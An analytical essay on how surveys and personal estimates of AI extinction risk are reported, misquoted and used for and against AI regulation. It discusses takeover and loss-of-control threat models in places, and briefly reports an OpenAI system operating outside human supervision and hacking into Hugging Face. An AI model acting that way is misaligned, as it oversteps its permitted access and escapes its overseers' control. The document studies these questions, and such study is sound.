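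Her figures for the UCL survey are right, but the two response rates aren't calculated in the same way. Her 15 per cent for AI Impacts counts everyone who entered any answer, while her 4 per cent for UCL counts only people whose answers the UCL team kept. The share who started the UCL survey was 7.6 per cent, the response rate O'Donovan and colleagues give. The shares who reached the end were 5.3 per cent for UCL and 14 per cent for AI Impacts. AI Impacts' response rate was still at least twice as high, rather than the nearly four times her figures imply.

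The UCL team excluded 1,058 of the 5,318 completed questionnaires because of a consent box on the form, which has no obvious connection with respondents' opinions of AI. Even if the excluded respondents had named existential risk twice as often as the others, the overall share would have been about 4 per cent.

Non-response is a more serious problem, as it is for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues assume "some self-selection bias", since people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of AI researchers. They cite Grace's criticism only in a footnote and don't rebut it. They argue that surveys like hers hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science by asking for the probability of a catastrophe. More than 75 per cent of their respondents worked in universities, but Karanam reports that the 3 per cent figure was about the same in industry, so a shortage of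 company researchers probably didn't affect it much.

The date of the survey may matter more. As Tech Brew pointed out, the team collected the answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply. Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry than those who thought it was not (5 per cent against 1). If recent progress has convinced more researchers that artificial general intelligence is coming, the 3 per cent share may have grown since 2024.

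### How "most worried" became "worried"

Karanam, one of the survey's authors, used the figure in an article in autumn 2025, a month after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She wrote, accurately enough, that only 3 per cent of researchers were "most worried" about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence. But the title was a question about whether AI researchers were concerned about the existential threat, followed by "Our survey suggests not". This already presented a finding about researchers' greatest worry as one about whether they worried at all.

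In December 2025 Jack Stilgoe, another co-author, presented the survey to a policy audience in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a webinar on AI ethics and governance hosted by the Indian research institute ICRIER. The March 2026 paper then included the 3 per cent figure in its abstract. The word "prioritise" was fair, but the abstract omitted the 4 per cent who named alignment and control, a caveat Karanam had included.

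According to Intelligibberish, the journal Nature used the figure on 21 April 2026 in an article asking whether warnings of AI doom were realistic. Intelligibberish published its own article six days later. The sentence under its headline says that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their top concern. That is close to what the survey found, so a reader who gets past the headline can correct it. The article then describes the respondents as the people "actually building the systems", although most worked in universities and some did highly theoretical work. The article also leaves out the alignment category.

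The headline is wrong. It is defensible to say that "only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry", and better to add that another 4 per cent named alignment and control. A speaker who quotes the 3 per cent to show that researchers see hardly any danger, and omits the alignment answers, is citing selectively.

### What the figure implies for regulation

These writers are arguing about which AI harms to regulate, and none of them concludes that governments should leave AI alone. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of "speculating on future potential risks". Intelligibberish complains that talk of doom draws money and attention away from biased hiring tools, deepfakes and automated weapons. The argument is older than the survey. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks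 today* said that the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

Most of the survey's respondents were also open to rules. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and more than 65 per cent wanted some limit on the text and images companies can use to train models. An opponent of all AI laws who quotes the 3 per cent but omits these answers is citing selectively.

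The survey better supports opponents of limits on developing AI. Karanam observes that the respondents' focus on how people use AI matches recent calls from "techno-optimists" to regulate its use rather than its development. On that view, a law might punish someone who makes a deepfake but would not require a company to test a powerful model before releasing it. However, concern about misuse doesn't show which law would work better, since testing before release could also make a model harder to misuse.

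Anyone who uses the 3 per cent to argue that extinction should not drive regulation must also assume that lawmakers should follow researchers' greatest worries. Few people would apply this rule consistently. Only 4 per cent of answers mentioned privacy, 1.3 per cent the environment and 0.9 per cent fraud, and hardly anyone takes this as a reason to drop laws on those subjects. A law against one danger also doesn't always take resources from another, though Intelligibberish is right that money spent on alignment research can't also pay for checks on hiring software.

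The abstract of *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) calls the *Nature* editorial "a serious failure of judgement" because the journal had not considered the consequences of being wrong. The same argument applies to the survey. If extinction is possible, neglecting it could be a mistake that nobody survives to correct, however few people name it as their greatest worry. The argument's weakness is that it works for any imagined disaster that is large enough. Someone still has to argue that extinction from AI is likely enough to matter, and a survey of greatest worries doesn't measure how likely it is.

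The figure also can't show which laws researchers want, so pollsters have to ask about that directly. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40 per cent said development of the most advanced systems should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

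## The "more than 10 per cent" statements of September 2026

AI Impacts published its latest survey of researchers in September 2026, but the number that people argued about that month came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Other well-known researchers gave or endorsed figures over the following weeks, and much of the public argument moved from surveys to individuals' estimates.

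One person's estimate is easy to quote because it has no response rate and no median and mean to choose between. But a reporter can still leave out the event it covers, its time window or the condition it depends on. The listener also needs to know why this person, out of thousands of researchers, is giving a number.

### Four statements in four weeks

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who considers such predictions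 irresponsible, writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the whole thread passed 170 million views within days.

Coxon gave no probability. He described what other people believe could happen, and someone who thinks an event has a one in a thousand chance can also say it "could" happen.

Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he used "we" for the belief that AI could kill all humans, but "I personally" for the number. Reporting that Anthropic's researchers put the risk above 10 per cent therefore attributes one man's estimate to his colleagues. "More than 10 per cent" also has no upper limit, so it fits an estimate of 12 per cent as well as one of 60. Hubinger added that present chatbots pose a low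 risk of extinction. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to make today's AI possible, told BBC Newsnight the same week that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". These remarks are consistent, because many numbers can be reasonable when nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Hinton seems to have accepted a figure that was already in the news, and he might have said the same of 5 or 20 per cent. On CNN he had said that anyone giving such a probability was "just making a wild guess". Anyone who cites Hinton as an authority who "puts the risk at 10 per cent" is citing selectively if they leave out these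 doubts.

Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate on 3 October. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. He adds that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The deaths could come after that period, so "a 50 per cent chance of extinction within ten years" would misquote him.

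Irving writes that he isn't claiming precision and wants to highlight how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. His 50 per cent is therefore partly an expression of ignorance, and such a number can depend on how one divides the possibilities. Someone with no information who split the future evenly into "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" would arrive at 50 per cent. If she split it evenly into extinction, survival without power and survival in control, she would arrive at 33 per cent. Irving also has arguments about what AI systems could do and want and how people would respond, but his 50 per cent is not precise enough to be read as exactly five times Hinton's 10 per cent.

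Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and OpenAI board member, first backed Coxon without giving a number. On 10 September he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November he had given two numbers in a lecture that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. The table quotes all these statements verbatim.

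| Speaker | Figure | Event | Window | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 8 September | None | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger, September | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | None |
| Hinton, September | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None |
| Irving, 3 October | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None for the deaths | None |
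| Christiano, November | "Maybe 20 percent" | Normal life becomes impossible because people are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage | Within a year | None |
| Christiano, November | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | None | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

Only Christiano's coin flip is conditional, because it assumes the most reckless path. Each of the other figures already includes whatever chance the speaker gives to governments or companies stepping in. Irving uses his 50 per cent to argue for pausing AI development now, but the figure alone doesn't show how much he thinks a pause would lower the risk. Christiano's remarks are a little more useful here, because he also said that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. But he gave no number for that case, so we can't calculate how much he thinks those policies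 would lower the risk.

### How the next decade became this decade

Hubinger's decade runs until September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away. Hubinger's reply began by agreeing with Coxon, and many articles quoted the two posts together. Some writers gave Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date.

The next morning, Fox Business accurately kept "over" and "within next decade" in the headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it, which also credits the estimate to Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" in general. Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"* says that the people creating AI believe it could kill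 us by the end of the decade, "with one saying its over 10%".

The clearest case is Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which quotes Hubinger's post word for word but a few paragraphs later refers to "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". Shendruk thinks the number is worthless, so she had no reason to make it more frightening. The mistake is easy to make, because "the next decade" is easily confused with "this decade", and a round year is shorter than either.

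The mistake matters because a 10 per cent chance by 2030 is a much stronger claim than a 10 per cent chance within ten years. If the ten-year risk is exactly 10 per cent and spread evenly, the risk by the end of 2030 is a little over 4 per cent. Hubinger may not spread the risk evenly, since his worry depends on when superintelligence arrives, but he gave no figure for 2030.

Other reports were ambiguous about the timeframe. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster Scripps, refers to AI exterminating humanity "within the decade". Some readers will take this to mean within ten years and others to mean by 2030.

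Wilkins made a larger error with Christiano, opening his article by suggesting that a coin toss may be "the best odds we get" for averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano gave those odds for the fastest and most careless path, so they were nearer to the worst he described, and he attached no date to them. He used the one-year window for his 20 per cent estimate, which covers a wider event that includes people surviving but being unable to live normally.

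Lists of individual estimates have a similar problem. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction. She lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "above 0 per cent", Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, Elon Musk at 10 to 30 per cent and the author Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95 per cent. Her table gives no dates, and Amodei's range was for things going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, not for extinction. International Business Times Australia keeps that distinction but calls these "different numbers on the same claim". The claim they have in common is that AI is dangerous, which is too vague to have a probability.

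### Who gives a number

Zeteo collected nine experts who warn that AI could soon kill everyone, and International Business Times Australia chose five. Both titles make the selection clear. An editor could fill such a list whether one expert in ten or nine in ten were alarmed, so the number of names doesn't show how common the view is.

Many of the people on these lists also know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the AI safety community "a small world" and notes that two of the alarmed people it quotes, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR, are married. Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, and Hubinger and Coxon were colleagues. People who have discussed the same arguments for years tend to reach similar numbers, so agreement among nine of them is weaker evidence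 than agreement among nine strangers.

On the other hand, company staff know things that outsiders don't. Hubinger's fear is about AI systems speeding up AI research, and outsiders have little evidence about that. METR reported on 5 November that progress at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Selection may hide concern as well as exaggerate it. Coxon wrote that executives express fears in private that they tone down in the press. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Coxon and Marks are right, senior staff are more worried than their public statements suggest. An anonymous survey of the companies' employees could test this.

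Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that says it broadly agrees with Coxon, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In his, Irving repeats his coin-flip estimate. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Smartmania reports that the makers admit in their notes that the sample is not representative. They approached people through their own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. They had also published only 12 of the 22 interviews they filmed.

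This is a good disclosure, and anyone who quotes the series should repeat it. A speaker who says that "insiders at the leading AI companies put the risk at 10 to 50 per cent" without it is citing selectively. Readers should also remember that Irving's 50 per cent is one person's estimate, though it appears in the interviews, in his essay and in news coverage such as *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026).

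Surveys can have the same problem as lists of quotations if the respondents belong to a group that formed because its members were worried. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, which was the median for machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

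People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it, and the organisers warn that their sample is likely to lean towards concern. The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent put most of his probability on effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, and another thought extinction itself less than 10 per cent likely. The claim that "AI safety leaders see a 25 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" would therefore have the right number but the wrong cause and event. The respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 14 to 50 per cent.

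Before the Harvard talk in March, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent. The figure is approximate because Kestin and Soares calculated it from the midpoints of the answer ranges. They say the audience was self-selected, since people chose to attend an event with a provocative title about extinction. Their data support this. People who knew little about the subject gave roughly the same estimates before the talk as people who knew a lot. If knowledge of the arguments had produced the high figures, the newcomers should have started lower. It is more likely that the talk attracted people who were already worried. An advocate can cite the result as the view of a concerned audience, but not as the view of "the public" or "people at Harvard", since only 25 of the 89 had a university affiliation and half worked outside academia.

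Some experts won't give a number, so medians leave them out. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, 60 to 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. A headline citing only those three would be accurate but would leave out most of the experts asked. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

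### Why 241 chatbots are not 241 witnesses

The language models that Kauk questioned in November gave a median of 10 per cent, the same figure as in Hubinger's post and Hinton's interview. Their answers probably reflect published polls, as Kauk warns, so they would give an advocate little independent support for the figure. In 18 per cent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

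Agreement among the 241 models adds little evidence, because their 33 developers train them on much of the same writing and then adjust them in similar ways. The models' estimates varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. In addition, 88 per cent of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the cause and almost none gave human misuse, even though many researchers worry most about misuse. Both results look like an average of what people have written.

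This explanation doesn't account so well for the higher estimates from more expensive models, which are usually more capable. A very cheap model gave about 7 per cent, and a costly one gave 13. Kauk raises the possibility that capable systems know something about their own abilities, but he says his data don't show it. He suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates and asking them again. For now, a speaker who cites both the researchers and the models is probably counting some of the same opinions twice.

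### The 63 per cent in Politico's poll

The week after Coxon resigned, the news organisation Politico asked the public. Its pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives these answers on the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity:

| Answer | Share |
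|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Total for at least a moderate risk | 63% |

The article correctly says that about two-thirds saw "at least a moderate risk", though the figure was 63 per cent. The line under the headline wrongly says that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", an answer only 26 per cent chose. Leaving out "at least" makes the public look more united and less alarmed than it was, since 37 per cent chose something stronger than "moderate".

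An opponent of regulation could use the same poll to say that only 37 per cent of Americans think the risk is more than moderate. Both this figure and the advocate's 63 per cent are accurate, but they use different cut-offs. The poll is hard to compare with Hubinger's estimate because respondents chose words instead of percentages and the question did not specify a date. One person might call a 1 per cent chance of human extinction a significant risk, while another might call 10 per cent moderate.

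The interviews began less than a week after Coxon's thread, so the poll can't separate lasting opinions from reactions to the news. About half of respondents believed that AI leaders who give such warnings were sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

In Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought destruction almost certain. They differed more on policy, with 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters favouring a pause. Overall, 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Advocates of a pause would do better to quote the answers on policy than the 63 per cent, because people who see a moderate risk may still want AI companies to carry on.

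### The researcher survey of 7 November

On 7 November, Sandle reported a majority for slowing or stopping development, which matches the Cybernews poll of October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development and another 15.7 per cent wanted to suspend it temporarily, about 55 per cent in total. "Stopping" is a fair summary only if the reader understands that the stop would be temporary.

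Cybernews collected the answers from 1 to 9 October, so the opinions in the November story were already a month old. French and Romanian articles had covered the same 103 people, so anyone who counts reports instead of surveys could mistake one poll for three.

Alliancy adds that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 51 per cent did. The difference does not mean that researchers have become less worried, because the older figure combines three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment, mostly without a date, and with 103 answers the margin of sampling error is about 10 percentage points.

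Sandle writes that the survey suggests unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. In 2023, 35 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed already wanted slower progress, but a majority for slowing down would be new. Such a majority is plausible after the summer's incidents and the September warnings, but the two surveys used different samples and answer options, and a larger survey would have to confirm it.

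The headline mentions self-improving systems, but when Cybernews asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent of respondents chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. An advocate of rules against self-improving AI can still quote the nearly two-thirds who found a major risk from such systems at least somewhat plausible, but should say that this figure again combines two answers.

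### From the numbers to the bills

Campaigners still cite surveys alongside the personal estimates. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a public-affairs programme in Washington State that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey gives AI roughly a one in ten chance of killing everyone if people go on developing it. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him without correction. His figure matches the median in the latest survey, but that median also covers severe disempowerment, which he left out. Campaigners made the same error with the 2022 survey. Scher also added the condition that people go on developing AI, but this changes little because the question was about future advances in AI.

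The best-known bill of that autumn doesn't seem to rely much on any probability estimate. In August, before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies, urging them to pause development because of catastrophic risks. He then introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit work on superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Blaze Media quotes a percentage from him. This spares him an argument over whether the right figure is 5 or 50 per cent, but it also leaves his listeners without a probability they could use to weigh the danger against the downsides of a ban.

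The Los Angeles Times article that reports Hubinger's estimate also mentions Sanders' bill and two new Californian laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. The estimate fits Sanders' bill better, because Hubinger was talking about superintelligence and described the extinction risk from present chatbots as low. An advocate who quotes his "more than 10 per cent" in support of rules for present chatbots should also quote what he said about their risk.

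## How opponents of regulation use or reject the numbers

The best-known opponents of AI laws seldom quote a probability of catastrophe, and Senator Sanders didn't quote one either when he called for a ban on superintelligence. Opponents could cite a lower figure than advocates do, point out how widely experts disagree, deny that such figures mean anything, or argue that something else matters more, such as growth, jobs or competition with China. Most of the prominent statements from 2023 to 2026 avoid probabilities and focus on the downsides of regulation.

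### Andreessen and the toaster

Marc Andreessen, an American investor who co-founded the venture-capital firm a16z, published a widely read essay against AI regulation in June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he was responding to what he called a "hysterical freakout" among politicians in Washington. TIME and the New York Times had printed versions of the "half of AI researchers" claim that spring. In his argument about extinction, Andreessen neither disputes that figure nor offers a lower one, because he thinks the question itself is a mistake.

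Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" because it treats a machine as a living creature. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He says it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then asks what hypothesis people who fear this are testing, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He says their main answer is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

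Andreessen's toaster argument addresses only the risk that AI develops a will of its own. A person could use a program without one to design a virus, and Andreessen lists people doing bad things with AI as a separate risk. AI Impacts' general question also covers misuse, so a respondent who agreed with everything he says about machines could still answer 5 per cent.

The argument is also weak on the risk it does address, loss of control. A chess program blocks its opponent's plans because that helps it win, even though it doesn't want things as an animal does. People who fear a loss of control worry about a system that pursues some task in this way against human interests, and such a system need not be alive. In margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs also points out that it describes AI in two ways. Andreessen first promises every child an "infinitely compassionate"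 AI tutor, but later describes AI as only code when he discusses the dangers.

Andreessen's demand for a test is a better objection, since nobody could check a forecast of extinction after the event. But his own prediction that AI will never develop goals can't be confirmed either. His claim that people control AI is easier to check. Gulf News, in a story from the news agency AFP, reports that OpenAI technology "operating outside human supervision" hacked into Hugging Face. This was far from extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with his description of AI as a machine under its owners' control.

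Much of Andreessen's essay is about motives. He compares the campaign for AI rules to the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which sincere Baptists demanded and bootleggers profited from. He writes that the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who want rules that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors, and he puts paid safety researchers in the same group. In 2026 some sceptics made a similar point about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both expected to go public soon. They said that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in.

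A licensing rule can protect companies that can afford the licence, which is a good reason to read a bill closely, but this doesn't show how large the danger is. A salaried safety researcher who says the risk is high and an investor in AI companies who says it is low both have a financial interest, but either could be right.

### Lives, China and a California bill

Andreessen also argues that caution does harm. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a second text, his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, in which he writes that AI "can save lives — if we let it". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

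Andreessen's point that slowing AI would delay lifesaving benefits is fair, but it needs numbers as much as the advocates' argument does. Judging it requires knowing roughly how many lives AI might save and how long a given law would delay the benefit. A rule that makes companies test a model before release might delay a new drug by some months, while a ban on superintelligence might delay it by decades. Someone could therefore accept his point as a reason to reject the ban but not the testing rule.

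The argument about competition with China has the same weakness. Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers', Warns the Bigger Danger is China Gaining AI Dominance*, which reposts a CNBC report on the June essay, sums up his view in its headline. According to Gulf News, President Trump said he didn't want to restrict AI companies so much that America would suddenly "come in second to China". Neither man says how likely a particular law is to make the United States lose its lead. Opponents who dismiss extinction estimates as guesswork, but rely on a guess that regulation would mean losing to China, apply a standard of evidence only to the other side. National security concerns also delayed recent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, so Trump's government has not treated the race as decisive in every case.

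In 2024 the main American fight over AI rules concerned SB 1047, a Californian bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage. These events are far smaller than extinction and closer to the "major harm" that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought 62 per cent likely by 2050. An opponent who proved that the risk of extinction was one in a thousand would therefore not have shown that the bill was pointless, and an advocate who cited a 10 per cent risk of extinction would also have been citing the wrong event.

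Critics of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, mostly objected on grounds other than the probability of catastrophe. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether they would be used in high-risk settings, though he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

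PauseAI's list of personal estimates includes a figure below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid.

| Statement | Main reply to the danger | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's essay, June 2023 | The question is unscientific, and the benefits and China matter more | None |
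| Andreessen's manifesto, October 2023 | AI will save lives | None |
| OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, August 2024 | The bill would slow innovation | None |
| Newsom's veto, September 2024 | The bill covers the wrong models | None |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Opportunity matters more | None |
| Trump, quoted in September 2026 | China would overtake the United States | None |
| LeCun, on PauseAI's list | The risk is negligible | Below 0.01% |

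Five of these seven statements weigh the danger against something else, and one of those five also rejects the question. Only LeCun gives a rival probability. None of the statements relies on disagreement among experts. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often less famous opponents quote a figure.

Opponents could have cited low figures, including the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the claim that only 3 per cent of researchers worry most about extinction. They may avoid these figures because quoting a probability concedes that it matters. An opponent who cites 0.38 per cent has to explain why a chance of about 1 in 260 that everyone dies this century is acceptable. Opponents can avoid having to explain this by calling the question unscientific.

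### No reference class, theory or track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who don't oppose regulation as such, make the most careful argument for ignoring the figures. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued in 2026, starts from the principle that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine. They argue that a forecaster whose number supports a law must therefore be able to explain where it came from.

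Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class, and its estimate might vary by about 20 per cent depending on which drivers it chooses. For extinction by AI, people have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

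A theory can sometimes make it possible to estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can estimate how often one large enough to cause a global disaster would occur. The future of AI depends on inventions and on governments, and no one has a comparable theory for either.

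The lack of a reference class undermines reassuring figures as much as alarming ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines drawing a trendline through the deaths that AI has caused so far. It would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about. An opponent who argues from the fact that AI has never come close to killing everyone makes the same mistake as an advocate who borrows the odds from some other kind of disaster.

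Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster overrates very rare events, so it can't make up for a lack of past cases or a theory. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The first is better only on events with less than a 1 per cent chance, which are few and each change the score very little. If the two forecast separate sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first scores better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

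These enormous numbers come from scoring all the forecasts together. Someone who looked only at the lowest forecasts would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and those probabilities are correct, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the events happens. Three hundred non-events would therefore be good evidence that she overestimates rare events. But nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the argument about track records depends on the argument about reference classes.

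Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures tend to be too high, because worried people are more likely to join the groups that produce estimates. The scoring rule used by Metaculus also imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor examine possible underestimates in less detail, because they think that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the numbers.

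Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which compares the probability with and without a law. A reader of their essay asked how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the probability. They could answer that the direction of an effect is often easier to judge than its size. Still, their claim needs as much support as an advocate's claim that restrictions would lower the risk, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

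They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs, and they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons, but they say policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, draws a similar distinction in the same Gulf News story. He calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" but urges governments to act. Opponents who quote Abbass, or the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, as an argument against all AI laws are citing selectively.

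### One in 50 or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament describes an experiment that gives critics of the figures their best evidence. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2 per cent, between the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the specialists' 3 per cent. The median for extinction from any cause was 5 per cent.

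In a follow-up survey, the team first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as the chance of a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), of being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

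The team introduced the odds format and the list of rare events together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the estimates. In a forum discussion of the report, one commenter suggested testing this by giving some people the rare events as percentages and others odds with everyday examples, such as a die landing on 5. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are slightly longer odds than the example about the presidency. Some respondents may have decided that extinction was rarer than the rarest event on the list and picked a slightly longer number. If so, the second answer is no more carefully considered than the first, which may reflect people's habit of writing round percentages.

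It is also unclear how much the effect applies to experts. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to be smaller for people who already had views on the subject or were used to probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, their 0.38 per cent would become about 1 in 260,000.

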